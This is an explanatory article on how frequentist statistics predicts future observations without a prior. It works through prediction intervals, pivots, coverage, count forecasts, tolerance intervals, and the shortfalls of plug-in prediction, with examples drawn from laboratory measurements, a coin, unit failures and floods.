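# How frequentist methods predict future observations without a prior

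## What does it mean to predict the next observation without a prior?

Statistical prediction uses past data to forecast an observation that nobody has made yet, such as the next reading from an instrument or the next flip of a coin. Its two main traditions differ over what a probability is. In Bayesian statistics, a probability is a degree of belief, which a person can hold about anything unknown. In frequentist statistics, a probability is the frequency with which a repeatable process gives a certain result. Frequentists therefore assign no probabilities to the constants of a statistical model, which stay the same from one repetition to the next. Bayesian prediction starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over those constants. Frequentists have to predict without one, and they have worked on the problem since the 1930s.

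### Samples, models and estimates

Suppose a laboratory measures the same quantity five times and gets the sample 9.1, 10.4, 9.8, 11.2 and 10.0. To predict a sixth measurement, a statistician usually assumes a model, which describes how the numbers arise but leaves a few constants unknown. For measurements like these, the model is usually that each one is an independent draw from a normal distribution, the bell curve. This model has two parameters, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, which are fixed but unknown numbers that give the curve's centre and measure its width. For a coin that has landed heads three times in three flips, the model needs only one parameter, the chance θ of heads on any flip.

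The likelihood is the probability (or, for continuous measurements, the probability density) that the model gives to the observed data, viewed as a function of the parameter. The three heads have likelihood θ³, which is 0.125 if the coin is fair and 0.729 if its chance of heads is 0.9, so the second value fits the data better. But θ³ is not a probability distribution for θ. The area under it between 0 and 1 is 1/4 rather than 1, and it does not give the probability that the coin is fair.

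An estimator is a rule that turns any sample into a guess at a parameter. One popular rule picks the parameter value with the highest likelihood. For the five measurements, it estimates μ by their average, 10.1. For σ, most statisticians instead use the sample standard deviation. They add up the squared distances from the average (2.40 here), divide by one less than the number of measurements, and take the square root, which gives 0.77. For the coin, the likelihood is highest at θ = 1, which would mean the coin never lands tails, though three flips are weak evidence for that.

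### Estimating and predicting

Estimation concerns a parameter, while prediction concerns a quantity that can be observed. The laboratory can never observe μ directly, but it will observe the sixth measurement and can then check how good the forecast was.

Say the laboratory forecasts the sixth measurement, $X_6$, by the average of the first five, $\bar X$. The error of that forecast splits into two parts:

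$$X_6 - \bar X = (X_6 - \mu) - (\bar X - \mu).$$

The forecast error has two parts, the scatter of the new value around the true mean and the error in the estimate of that mean. Since the sixth measurement is independent of the first five, the variances of the two parts (the squares of their standard deviations) add up to σ² + σ²/5. Using 0.77 as the estimate of σ, the standard deviation is 0.77 for the scatter, 0.35 for the error in the estimated mean, and 0.85 for the forecast error.

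More data reduce the error of the average but not the scatter of the next reading. After 500 measurements, the error would be down to about 0.03, while the scatter would still be roughly 0.77. This is why a range for the next observation is always wider than a confidence interval for the mean, which is a range meant to contain the parameter, as an explanatory article by the standards organisation ASTM points out. Similarly, someone who knows for certain that a coin's θ is one half still has no idea how the next flip will land.

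A sound forecast has to allow for both the scatter of the next observation and the error in the estimate. The scatter is easier to account for because the model describes it. The estimation error is harder, and frequentist and Bayesian methods handle it differently.

### The Bayesian answer

Bayesians deal with both errors in one formula. Write x for the observed data, y for a possible value of the next observation and θ for whatever parameters the model has. The Bayesian predictive distribution is then

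$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid x)\, d\theta .$$

The factor p(y | θ) is the forecast the model would give if θ were known, so it accounts for the scatter in new observations. The factor p(θ | x) is the posterior, the distribution of the parameter given the data, and it accounts for the uncertainty in estimating θ. The integral averages the model's forecasts over all values of θ, weighted by posterior probability. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, rescaled so that the total probability is one.

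The coin shows how this goes. Take a uniform prior, which treats every chance of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Multiplying by the likelihood θ³ and rescaling gives the posterior 4θ³. If the chance of heads were θ, the next flip would land heads with probability θ, so the forecast is

$$\int_0^1 \theta \cdot 4\theta^3 \, d\theta = \frac{4}{5}.$$

The same calculation for r successes in m trials gives (r + 1)/(m + 2). This is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces its history from the eighteenth century on. According to *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability* (Stigler, 1986), that memoir was the first widely read presentation of "inverse probability", the old name for reasoning from data back to their causes. Laplace later applied the rule to the sunrise. Counting 1,826,213 days since the start of recorded history, he put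 the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. Zabell thinks Laplace may have been ridiculed more for that sentence than for any other.

The answer of 4/5 depends on the prior as well as on the flips. Before the first flip, the rule gives heads a probability of one half, and every later forecast starts from there. The forum essay *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* says the rule therefore typically overestimates the chance of events that have never happened. Someone who took the coin from a shop till might start with a prior as concentrated around one half as if 49 heads and 49 tails had already come up. After the same three heads, that person would correctly calculate a forecast of 53/103, or about 0.51.

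Doubts about the uniform prior go back to Thomas Bayes. He died before publishing his essay, and his friend Richard Price reported that Bayes had come to wonder whether everyone would accept this assumption. Removing the parameter does not resolve these doubts. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad replaced the coin's unknown chance with an urn holding a finite number of balls, each black or white. Someone draws m balls without replacement and finds them all black. This setup has no infinite run of trials and no "chance" in Laplace's sense, yet the probability that the next ball is black is still (m + 1)/(m + 2), whatever the size of the urn. Broad got this result by assuming that all possible mixtures of black and white were equally likely to begin with, which is a prior over the contents of the urn.

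### What a frequentist may and may not average over

A frequentist cannot write down the posterior in the formula above. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) gives the example of a falling feather and g, the acceleration due to gravity. No experiment would yield several different values of g, so it makes no sense to ask how often g takes a given value. The same is true of μ and the coin's θ.

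Unlike the parameter, the sample has a distribution in the frequentist sense, because the laboratory can take five new measurements and the owner of the coin can flip it again. The future value has one too, and both distributions involve the unknown parameter. Yao (2024), in *Bayesian prediction and the likelihood principle*, explains that for a Bayesian the parameter and the next data point are both random variables, and inferring one is the same operation as predicting the other. A comment under the blog post *Prediction isn’t everything, but everything is prediction* (2024) credits the statistician Don Rubin with the idea that future observations and unknown parameters are both just missing data.

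The frequentist must also specify what would be repeated. Someone who got three heads in three flips might have planned to flip three times or to flip until the third head. The likelihood is θ³ under both plans, but a repetition would always take three flips under the first and often more under the second. Yao makes this point with nine successes in ten trials, and adds that Bayesians can ignore the plan when inferring θ but must decide what a new round of data would look like to form and check predictions.

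In 2006 the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that everybody agrees it is right to be Bayesian about predictions, and that the disagreement is over estimation, namely whether to average over a distribution for the unknown parameters. He was discussing a psychological study of how people predict such things as human life spans and the box-office takings of films. His remark seems right for cases like those. Life spans vary from person to person and are recorded, so a statistician who wants to forecast how long a sixty-year-old will live can start from the recorded distribution, drop everyone who died before sixty, and work with the rest. This is Bayesian reasoning, but a frequentist has no reason to object to it, because the prior is itself a frequency.

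The coin is harder because, under the model, the flips are independent once θ is fixed, so the chance of heads on the fourth flip is θ whatever the first three showed. The three heads help predict the fourth flip only by giving information about θ. Turning that information into a probability with Bayes's theorem requires a prior distribution for θ, and nobody drew this coin from a population of coins with recorded biases. Gelman's remark does not solve this problem. Everyone may agree to condition on the past when predicting, but for both the coin and the five measurements that means averaging over the parameter, which is the step he says is in dispute. He does not say where the parameter's distribution would come from.

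### Coverage

Frequentists respond by attaching the probability to the method of forecasting. Let X be the sample before anyone has drawn it, Y the future value, and PI(X) the range that some rule computes from the sample. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2021), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, define an exact method as one for which

$$\Pr\nolimits_\theta\,[\,Y \in PI(X)\,] = 1 - \alpha ,$$

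where α is the error rate, 0.05 for a 95 per cent interval. The left-hand side is the coverage. The subscript means that the probability is worked out with the parameters set to θ, and since nobody knows θ, the equation has to hold for every value it could take. A method is conservative if its coverage is at least 1 − α, and asymptotically correct if its coverage approaches 1 − α as the sample grows.

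Both X and Y are random in this definition. Suppose the laboratory knew that σ was exactly 1 and used the rule "average of five measurements, plus or minus 2". If the average falls exactly on μ, the range will contain 95.4 per cent of future measurements. If the average misses μ by 0.9, about two of its standard deviations, the range will contain only 86 per cent. The rule's coverage is the average of this percentage over all the samples the laboratory might draw, which is 93.2 per cent. This coverage is the same whatever μ is, because μ cancels when one subtracts the average from the new value. Quantities like this difference, whose distribution does not depend on the parameters, are called pivots, and most exact prediction intervals are based on one.

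In *Confidence and Tolerance Intervals for the Normal Distribution*, a 1952 report for the US National Bureau of Standards, Frank Proschan explains that the stated percentage is the success rate over repeated pairs of samples, where each pair has a new first sample, used to compute the interval, and a new second sample. The success rate need not equal that percentage if one first sample is followed by many second ones. Proschan also noted that an interval with 95 per cent coverage for a single future observation is the same as one that contains 95 per cent of the population on average over repeated samples. The figure of 93.2 per cent above is an average of this kind.

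The repetitions can concern different quantities. In *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, Shafer and Vovk (2007) suppose that the statistician R. A. Fisher meant his formula for the normal distribution to be used in many separate problems, each with its own mean and variance. If the problems are independent and each prediction has a 95 per cent probability of success, about 95 per cent of the predictions will succeed.

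### Where the frequentist line began

Fisher derived that formula in *The Fiducial Argument in Statistical Inference* (1935). He took a sample from a normal population and asked for the distribution of "an additional observation, x, not yet made". He noted that with inverse probability, one would first have to find the joint distribution of the parameters and then use it to find the distribution of the new observation. His own argument gave that distribution directly, without a prior. He called it a fiducial distribution, his term for distributions obtained in this way.

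Tian and colleagues credit G. A. Baker, who was working on predicting a future sample mean in the same year, with the correct frequentist reading of Fisher's interval, though Baker gave it only implicitly. S. S. Wilks arrived at the same formula in 1941 when he asked how large a sample a manufacturer needs to set limits that will contain a given share of the output on average. The intervals still had no settled name. In his 1952 report, Proschan wrote of "a confidence interval for a single future observation". In the 1953 journal version he proposed "prediction interval" instead, because a confidence interval generally refers to the parameters of a population. Tian and colleagues believe this was the first use of the phrase. The term became common in engineering and applied statistics from the late 1960s.

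## How can an interval be guaranteed to cover a future value when the parameters are unknown?

Fisher, Wilks and Proschan arrived at the same interval for the next draw from a normal distribution. It is based on a pivot, a quantity whose distribution doesn't depend on the unknown parameters μ and σ.

### The normal prediction interval

The laboratory has n measurements and wants a range that will contain the next one 95 per cent of the time, whatever μ and σ happen to be. It starts from the forecast error, $X_{n+1} - \bar X$. Subtracting the average cancels μ, and the two variances add up as before, so the error has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

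$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac1n\right).$$

Dividing the error by its standard deviation, σ√(1 + 1/n), gives a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1), which lies between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95 per cent of cases. If the laboratory knew σ, it could use the average plus or minus 1.96σ√(1 + 1/n) as the interval.

It does not know σ, so it divides by the sample standard deviation s instead:

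$$T = \frac{X_{n+1} - \bar X}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}.$$

There are no parameters in this formula, but that alone does not make T a pivot, because its distribution might still depend on σ. To check, write each measurement as $X_i = \mu + \sigma Z_i$, where the $Z_i$ are independent standard normal variables. The average is then $\mu + \sigma \bar Z$, and s is σ times $s_Z$, the sample standard deviation of the first n values of Z. Putting these into the formula gives

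$$T = \frac{\sigma (Z_{n+1} - \bar Z)}{\sigma\, s_Z\sqrt{1 + 1/n}} = \frac{Z_{n+1} - \bar Z}{s_Z\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}.$$

The subtraction cancels μ and the division cancels σ, so T depends only on standard normal variables. It therefore has the same distribution for every normal population.

That distribution is Student's t with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The University of Maryland teaches this standard result as the theorem behind the prediction interval. There are n − 1 degrees of freedom because s comes from n deviations that must add up to zero, so only n − 1 of them are free to vary. The curve resembles the standard normal but has heavier tails, because s is sometimes much too small, which makes T large. With five measurements, and so four degrees of freedom, T lies between −2.776 and 2.776 in 95 per cent of cases.

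Write t for this cut-off. The statement that T lies between −t and t is an inequality about the future value, and multiplying through by s√(1 + 1/n) and adding the average turns it into

$$\bar X - t\,s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac1n} \;\le\; X_{n+1} \;\le\; \bar X + t\,s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac1n}.$$

The rearranged inequality holds exactly when the original one does, so it also has probability 95 per cent. The laboratory has an average of 10.1 and an s of 0.775, and √(1 + 1/5) is 1.095. The half-width is 2.776 × 0.775 × 1.095 = 2.36, so the prediction interval for the sixth measurement runs from 7.74 to 12.46. If the laboratory had known that σ was 0.775, the half-width would have been 1.66. The half-width is about 0.7 larger because the laboratory had to estimate σ from five measurements.

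### Why the interval does not shrink to a point

The 95 per cent confidence interval for μ uses the same t and s but has √(1/n) where the prediction interval has √(1 + 1/n). For the five measurements it runs from 9.14 to 11.06, less than half the width of the prediction interval.

Proschan tabulated how many sample standard deviations the laboratory's interval must extend on each side of the average. The table shows his figures for a 95 per cent prediction interval beside the corresponding figures for the mean.

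| Measurements | Next observation | Mean μ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.56 | 8.98 |
| 5 | 3.04 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 2.08 | 0.37 |
| 120 | 1.99 | 0.18 |
| Limit | 1.96 | 0 |

With two measurements the interval is so wide as to be nearly useless, because two measurements give very little information about σ. The interval narrows quickly at first, then improves little after thirty measurements. The multiple for the mean keeps falling towards zero, while the multiple for the next observation approaches 1.96, its value when μ and σ are known exactly.

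Proschan also gave a formula that connects the two columns. Suppose a chemist has measured the iron content of a solution n₁ times and wants limits for the average of n₂ further measurements. The limits are

$$\bar X_1 \pm t\,s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}.$$

Setting n₂ = 1 gives the prediction interval. As n₂ grows, the second average approaches μ and the limits approach those of the confidence interval for the mean. For the laboratory's data, the limits for the average of five more measurements are 8.74 and 11.46, an interval wider than the confidence interval but narrower than the prediction interval.

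### Cox's general recipe

In 1975 the statistician David Cox described two general ways to build such intervals, both set out in a review by Tian and colleagues. The first generalises the derivation above. It uses a pivot q(X, Y) that depends only on the sample and the future value, and a number c that q stays below with probability 1 − α. For an observed sample x, the interval consists of every y for which q(x, y) is at most c. If q is continuous, the coverage is exactly 1 − α. For the normal interval, q is the absolute value of T.

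The other way is to invert a hypothesis test. The statistician temporarily supposes that the future value might come from a distribution with a different parameter, and chooses a test of whether the old and new data share the same one. When they do share it, the test must reject with probability exactly α, whatever the parameter's value. The statistician then applies the test to the observed sample together with each candidate future value, and keeps the candidates that it does not reject.

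This works because the hypothesis being tested, that the future value shares its parameter with the past data, is true under the model. Rejecting the real future value is therefore a false alarm, which has probability α, so the interval includes that value with probability 1 − α.

For the five measurements, the obvious test is the t test for a difference in means, with the candidate value as a second sample of size one. A candidate of 12 gives T = 1.9/0.849 = 2.24, which is below the critical value of 2.776, so the test does not reject it. A candidate of 13 gives 3.42 and is rejected. The candidates that are not rejected are the numbers from 7.74 to 12.46, the same interval as before.

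*On Predictive Inference* (Hinkley, 1976) showed that neither recipe settles which interval to use, because the choice of test depends on the kind of difference the statistician wants to detect. A test for a different mean in the new measurement rejects values far from the average, while a test for a smaller standard deviation rejects values close to it. For the laboratory's data, the second test gives a prediction set containing every number except those between about 10.04 and 10.16, which is useless even though its coverage is exactly 95 per cent.

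Statisticians usually choose among tests by their power, the chance of detecting a real difference. Hinkley thought power rather remote from prediction, where everyone agrees that no difference exists. In practice people take the central interval because it is the shortest one with the required coverage. That is a sensible reason, but the coverage guarantee does not depend on it.

### Predicting counts

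The same approach needs some adjustment for the coin, because nothing can be subtracted or divided to remove θ from a count of heads. What removes it is conditioning on the total. Let X be the number of heads in n past flips and Y the number in the next m flips. Any particular sequence of n + m flips with r heads in it has probability $\theta^r(1-\theta)^{n+m-r}$, whatever order the heads come in. Given that the total is r, then, all the arrangements of those r heads are equally likely, and θ no longer matters. The chance that x of the heads fall among the first n flips is

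$$\Pr(X = x \mid X + Y = r) = \frac{\binom{n}{x}\binom{m}{r-x}}{\binom{n+m}{r}},$$

where $\binom{n}{x}$ is the number of ways to choose x things from n. This is the hypergeometric distribution. It also describes drawing n balls without replacement from an urn of n + m balls, r of them red. Tian and colleagues credit A. R. Thatcher with using it for prediction in 1964.

Suppose the coin's owner has seen three heads in three flips and plans ten more. For each possible number of future heads, we can ask how surprising the first three flips would be given that number.

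- If there were no more heads, the thirteen flips would contain three heads, all in the first three places. That has probability 1/286, or 0.35 per cent.
- With one more head, the chance that the first three flips are all heads is 1.4 per cent.
- With two more it is 3.5 per cent, and with three more it is 7.0 per cent.

Dropping every candidate at or below 5 per cent leaves a forecast of at least three heads in the next ten flips. This is a test inversion, because each step tests whether the old and new flips share the same θ. The calculation never uses a value for θ.

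The method is much less informative about a single further flip. If the fourth flip were tails, the four flips would contain three heads and one tail, and the chance that the tail came last would be 1/4. This is well above 5 per cent, so the 95 per cent prediction set contains both heads and tails. After n heads in a row this chance is 1/(n + 1), so the owner would need nineteen heads in a row before a 95 per cent set could exclude tails.

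Forecasts for counts also tend to cover more often than their stated level. If the owner wants 75 per cent coverage, the rule forecasts heads after three heads and allows either result otherwise. It can fail only if three heads are followed by a tail. Given a total of three heads in four flips, this happens with probability 1/4, and given any other total the rule never fails. Averaged over the totals, its failure rate is θ³(1 − θ), which is at most about 10.5 per cent, so its coverage is at least about 89.5 per cent. Similarly, the rule that gave "at least three heads in ten" has a coverage of more than 98 per cent for every θ.

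Thatcher's method is conservative because counts are whole numbers. A normal interval can end wherever the failure rate is exactly 5 per cent, but a rule for counts must either include a number or leave it out, and Thatcher's method always errs on the side of including it.

No rule of this kind can have exactly 95 per cent coverage for every coin. If θ is 1, every flip is certain to be heads, so any fixed rule is either always right or always wrong. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) notes more generally that exact coverage may be impossible when the future value is discrete.

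Some statisticians prefer to give up the strict guarantee. *Constructing Prediction Intervals Using the Likelihood Ratio Statistic* (2021) inverts an approximate test. For each candidate future count, the test compares how well one shared chance of success fits the old and new data with how well two separate chances fit them. With a correction for counts being whole numbers, the method's coverage in a numerical study was comparable to that of a benchmark designed for binomial counts. Unlike the benchmark, it also applies to other models.

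### Tolerance intervals

A prediction interval concerns one future value or a stated number of them. To describe a whole population, such as thousands of manufactured items, statisticians use a tolerance interval. *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package* (Young, 2017) defines this as a range that captures at least a given proportion of the population with a given level of confidence. A tolerance interval therefore has a second percentage, the proportion, in addition to the confidence level that a prediction interval has.

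Proschan illustrated the difference with an engineer who measures the voltages of 30 batteries and finds an average of 7.52 and a standard deviation of 0.90. Limits that will contain 95 per cent of the batteries on average are 5.65 and 9.39. These are also the 95 per cent prediction limits for one more battery. Proschan attributes the general theorem behind this match to Edward Paulson, who published it in 1943.

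The engineer might instead want limits that, with 95 per cent confidence, include at least 80 per cent of the batteries. Knowing the average coverage is not enough for this, because the engineer has only one sample, and the limits from some samples include nearly all the batteries while those from others include far fewer.

For the laboratory's five measurements, the tolerance interval that contains at least 95 per cent of the population with 95 per cent confidence extends about 5.1 sample standard deviations on either side of the sample mean, from roughly 6.2 to 14.0. The prediction interval extends only 3.04. The tolerance interval is wider because it must contain at least 95 per cent of the population in nineteen samples out of twenty, whereas the prediction interval need only contain 95 per cent on average, so samples that fall short can be offset by others that exceed it. As the sample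 size grows, both intervals approach μ ± 1.96σ.

A prediction interval suits someone who will buy one battery, while a tolerance interval is better for a manufacturer who will set a specification from one pilot run and apply it to a year's output.

### What the method needs in place of a prior

None of these calculations started from a probability distribution over μ, σ or θ, although a Bayesian whose prior density is proportional to 1/σ gets the same t interval. They did assume that the model had the right form, and an error in that assumption affects the prediction interval more than the confidence interval. Worcester Polytechnic Institute cautions its statistics students about this. With a reasonably large sample, the average is close to normal even if the population is not, so a confidence interval for the mean remains valid. A single future observation has the same distribution as the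 population, however large the sample is, so a prediction interval that assumes normality may not be valid.

For example, suppose the measurements are in fact spread evenly between two limits. After a very large sample, the "95 per cent" interval extends beyond both limits and contains every future value. If the measurements instead follow an exponential distribution, which has a long tail to the right and none to the left, the interval contains about 94.8 per cent of future values, but all the values it misses lie above it. An engineer who relied on the upper limit alone would expect 2.5 per cent of values to exceed it, but about 5.2 per cent would. Collecting more data does not fix either problem.

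A Bayesian needs a model too, but doing without a prior requires a model that has a pivot. The algebra for T used only the fact that each measurement equals μ plus σ times a variable with a known distribution, so it also works for other distributions of this form. Statisticians call these location-scale families, and Tian and colleagues list the logistic among them. The logarithms of lognormal and Weibull measurements also follow location-scale distributions, and the Weibull is a common model for the lifetimes of components. For most of these families no standard table gives the distribution of the pivot, but a computer can find it by simulating samples with μ = 0 and σ = 1, since the pivot has the same distribution for every μ and σ.

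Even in these families, whether the pivot works depends on how the data were collected. If an engineer testing twenty components stops at the tenth failure, the pivot still works. If the engineer stops after 1,000 hours instead, the number of failures depends on the unknown parameters, and the intervals' coverage is only asymptotically correct, not exact.

Many other models have no pivot. According to Hinkley, the pivotal approach fails for most discrete distributions. He also gave an example in which neither of Cox's recipes gives an exact prediction. A counter records how many particles arrive in each minute, at an unknown constant rate, and the goal is to predict the time until the next arrival. If the counter had instead recorded the time of each arrival, an exact prediction would be possible, because the next gap divided by the average of the past gaps would be a pivot in which the unknown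 rate cancels.

The gamma distribution, a standard model for quantities such as waiting times, causes trouble for another reason. One of its parameters changes the shape of the curve, and neither subtraction nor division removes that effect. Tian and colleagues compare several prediction methods for this model, all of them approximate.

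## What goes wrong when the estimate is treated as the true parameter?

For a model without a pivot, the simplest way to forecast is to estimate the parameters and treat the estimates as exact. Statisticians call this plug-in prediction, or the naive method. To get a 95 per cent interval, they fit the model to the data, usually by maximum likelihood, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the fitted distribution. The method needs no prior and works for almost any model that a computer can fit, but it allows for the scatter of the next observation while ignoring the error in the estimates.

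### The cost on five measurements

The normal model has a pivot, so the laboratory does not need the plug-in method, but the exact interval can be used to measure that method's error. The maximum-likelihood estimate of σ divides the sum of squares by 5 rather than 4, which gives √(2.40/5) = 0.69. The fitted curve has mean 10.1 and standard deviation 0.69, and its central 95 per cent runs from 8.74 to 11.46. The exact interval runs from 7.74 to 12.46, so the plug-in interval is one unit too short at each end.

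Its true coverage follows from the pivot T. The next measurement falls inside the plug-in interval when its distance from the average is less than 1.96 estimated standard deviations. Rewriting this in terms of T gives the condition

$$|T| < 1.96\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n+1}},$$

which for n = 5 means that T lies between −1.60 and 1.60. With four degrees of freedom this has probability 81.5 per cent, whatever μ and σ are. The interval therefore misses nearly one future measurement in five, when it should miss one in twenty.

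Three separate omissions cause the shortfall, and the table repairs them one at a time.

| Interval for the sixth measurement | Half-width | True coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in with the maximum-likelihood estimate of σ | 1.36 | 81.5% |
| Same, with the sample standard deviation s | 1.52 | 85.2% |
| Same, also allowing for error in the average | 1.66 | 87.8% |
| Same, with t in place of 1.96 (exact) | 2.36 | 95% |

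The last step matters most, because s is sometimes far below σ in a sample of five.

### Why the error shrinks like 1/n

The plug-in interval's coverage improves quickly with more data, from 89.0 per cent for ten measurements to 92.2 per cent for twenty and 94.5 per cent for a hundred. Tian and colleagues cite proofs, starting with Cox's 1975 paper, that plug-in intervals generally have a coverage error of order 1/n under smoothness conditions, so doubling a large sample roughly halves the error.

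That is faster than one might expect, since the error of an estimate typically shrinks only like 1/√n. To see why, write κ(θ̂) for the chance that the next observation falls inside the interval computed from the estimate θ̂. If the estimate happened to equal the true θ, this chance would be exactly 1 − α. Near θ, it is approximately

$$\kappa(\hat\theta) \approx 1 - \alpha + (\hat\theta - \theta)\,\kappa'(\theta) + \tfrac12 (\hat\theta - \theta)^2\,\kappa''(\theta),$$

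where κ′ and κ″ are the slope and the curvature of κ at θ. The coverage is the average of this over all the samples that might have arisen. In the second term, overestimates and underestimates largely cancel, leaving only the bias of the estimator, which is typically of order 1/n. In the third term they cannot cancel, but the average of the squared error is also of order 1/n. The coverage is therefore 1 − α + c(θ)/n, plus smaller terms, where c(θ) combines the bias, the variance, the slope and the curvature.

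The formula is easy to check for the laboratory that knew σ was 1 and used "average plus or minus 2". The average is unbiased, so only the curvature contributes to the loss of coverage. With κ″ = −0.216 and a variance of 1/5 for the average, the formula gives a loss of ½ × 0.216 × 0.2, or about 2.2 percentage points. This lowers the coverage from 95.4 to 93.2 per cent, within a tenth of a point of the exact value.

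When σ is also unknown, the same expansion gives c = −0.51 for the 95 per cent plug-in interval, for every normal population. The predicted shortfall in coverage is therefore 51/n percentage points. For a hundred measurements this is 0.5 points, which is correct, but for five it is 10 points, and the true shortfall is 13.5. The approximation is least accurate for small samples, where the correction is most needed.

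### Correcting the interval by algebra

If the coverage error is known to be about c(θ)/n, the statistician can aim off by that amount. In place of the error rate α, the correction uses

$$\alpha_c = \alpha + \frac{c(\theta)}{n}.$$

For twenty normal measurements, c/n is −2.5 points, so the statistician takes the central 97.5 per cent of the fitted curve instead of the central 95. The resulting interval has 95.4 per cent coverage. For five measurements, the rule fails because it would require the central 105 per cent of the curve.

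Another version, due to Ole Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox, moves the end points instead of the level. It finds the extra width needed by dividing the missing probability by the height of the fitted curve at the end point. *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Improved Prediction Intervals* (Kabaila and Syuhada, 2009) extended this from one-sided limits to intervals and showed that the remaining coverage error is of order $n^{-3/2}$. On the five measurements, the correction moves each end out by 0.60 and gives 8.14 to 12.06. This raises the coverage from 81.5 to 91.8 per cent, though the exact interval is still wider.

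These calculations were easy because c is the same for every normal population. In most models c depends on the unknown parameters, so the statistician has to plug estimates into the correction as well. More seriously, Tian and colleagues point out that c(θ) usually has no closed formula. For time series, in which each observation depends on earlier ones, Kabaila and Syuhada consider the algebra feasible only for the simplest models.

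The bias term is particularly troublesome because it depends on the choice of estimator. Suppose each value of a series is a fraction ρ of the one before, plus noise. Two standard estimators of ρ differ only in whether one sum of squares includes the last observation, but their biases are about −2ρ/n and −3ρ/n, so a correction worked out for one is wrong for the other. Kabaila and Syuhada found that, to the order they considered, the average position of the corrected limits does not depend on the bias, so a statistician can choose the estimator whose bias is easiest to calculate. The alternative is to find the coverage error by simulation, as the bootstrap correction does.

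### The coin that can never land tails

No adjustment of order 1/n fixes the fitted model's forecast for the coin. After three heads in three flips, the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is 1, so the fitted model gives tails a probability of zero. If the fourth flip lands tails, the forecast's log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the result, is infinite.

Coverage partly hides this failure. The plug-in 95 per cent set for the fourth flip excludes a result only when the first three flips all agree, so it fails only if the fourth flip then differs. This happens with probability 1/8 for a fair coin and less often for any other coin. The coverage is therefore never below 87.5 per cent, even though the method treats tails as impossible after three heads.

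The problem is easier to see in longer forecasts. After three heads in three flips, the plug-in method predicts with certainty that the next ten flips will all be heads. If the coin's true chance of heads is 0.9, three heads in a row are quite likely, but the next ten flips will include at least one tail about 65 per cent of the time. From the same data, the hypergeometric method predicted at least three heads in the next ten flips.

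Tian and colleagues note that any method built on the maximum-likelihood estimate runs into this difficulty when the past flips are all heads or all tails, because the fitted distribution then has no spread. Some methods adjust the data to get around this. One approximate method for counts, by K. Krishnamoorthy and Jie Peng, treats n successes in n trials as n − ½, so three heads in three flips count as two and a half. The adjustment gives sensible answers, but the choice of ½ over some other fraction doesn't follow from the likelihood.

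### When more data do not help

For a single future measurement, the plug-in error becomes negligible as the sample grows, because the estimates improve while the scatter of the next value stays the same. This reasoning fails when the quantity to predict grows along with the data. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* proves this for a common engineering problem, in which a manufacturer puts n units into service together, records the failures up to some date, and wants to know how many of the surviving units will fail in the next year.

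Suppose N of n units survive, and each survivor has probability p of failing within the year. The number of failures varies around Np with a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)), which grows like √n because N grows in proportion to n. The plug-in forecast centres on Np̂, where p̂ is the estimate of p, so its centre is off by N(p̂ − p). The error in p̂ shrinks like 1/√n, so N(p̂ − p) also grows like √n. The plug-in method accounts only for the variation around Np, and the error from estimating p does not become negligible relative to it as the group gets larger.

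The limiting coverage depends on v, the ratio of the variance the method ignores to the variance it includes. For an upper 95 per cent bound, the theorem's formula simplifies to Φ(1.645/√(1 + v)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the two variances are equal, the bound holds only 88 per cent of the time, even with millions of units. As v grows, the coverage falls towards 50 per cent.

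Two of the paper's data sets show the practical effect. In one, 80 of 10,000 units failed in the first 48 months, and management asked for a forecast of the next 12. The table compares the plug-in bounds with bounds from the paper's bootstrap methods, which account for the error in p̂ and have asymptotically correct coverage.

| | Failures so far | Plug-in 95% lower and upper bounds | Bootstrap 95% lower and upper bounds |
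|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 units, next 12 months | 80 | 23 and 42 | 20 and 46 or 47 |
| 20,000 heat-exchanger tubes, next 7 years | 8 | 138 and 180 | 28 and 4,343, or 23 and 1,890 |

The first difference is modest. The second is very large because eight cracked tubes in three years provide very little information about the next seven years. The two bootstrap methods give widely different upper bounds, and according to the paper, neither figure is likely to mean much except as a warning, which the plug-in bounds don't provide.

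The same thing happens with the coin if its owner flips it n times and then forecasts the number of heads in another n flips. The estimation error then contributes as much variance as the scatter of the future flips, so for large n the plug-in 95 per cent interval contains the actual number only about 83 per cent of the time. Tian and colleagues find that, for counts in general, the plug-in method becomes correct only if the future sample is small compared with the past one.

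### Rare floods and heatwaves

A sea wall has to withstand events rarer than any in the local records. Planners describe such events by return periods. The "200-year level" is the level that the yearly maximum exceeds with probability 1/200 in any year. To estimate it, climate researchers often fit a distribution to a few decades of yearly maxima by maximum likelihood and extrapolate into its tail.

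Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, tested this practice on simulated 50-year records. For each record, they fitted the distribution, estimated the 200-year level from the fit, and used the true distribution to calculate how often a new year would exceed that level. Averaged over 5,000 records, new years exceeded the fitted level 1.48 times as often as they should with a normal distribution, or about once in 135 years. With the generalised extreme value distribution, a three-parameter family that is standard for yearly maxima, they exceeded it 2.24 times as often as they should, or once in 89 years.

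Jewson and colleagues imagine a government with 1,000 independent flood defences, each designed to have a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, so it expects ten failures a year. In their extreme-value simulations, the fitted 100-year level was exceeded on average once every 59 years. A government that built its defences to that level should expect about seventeen failures a year.

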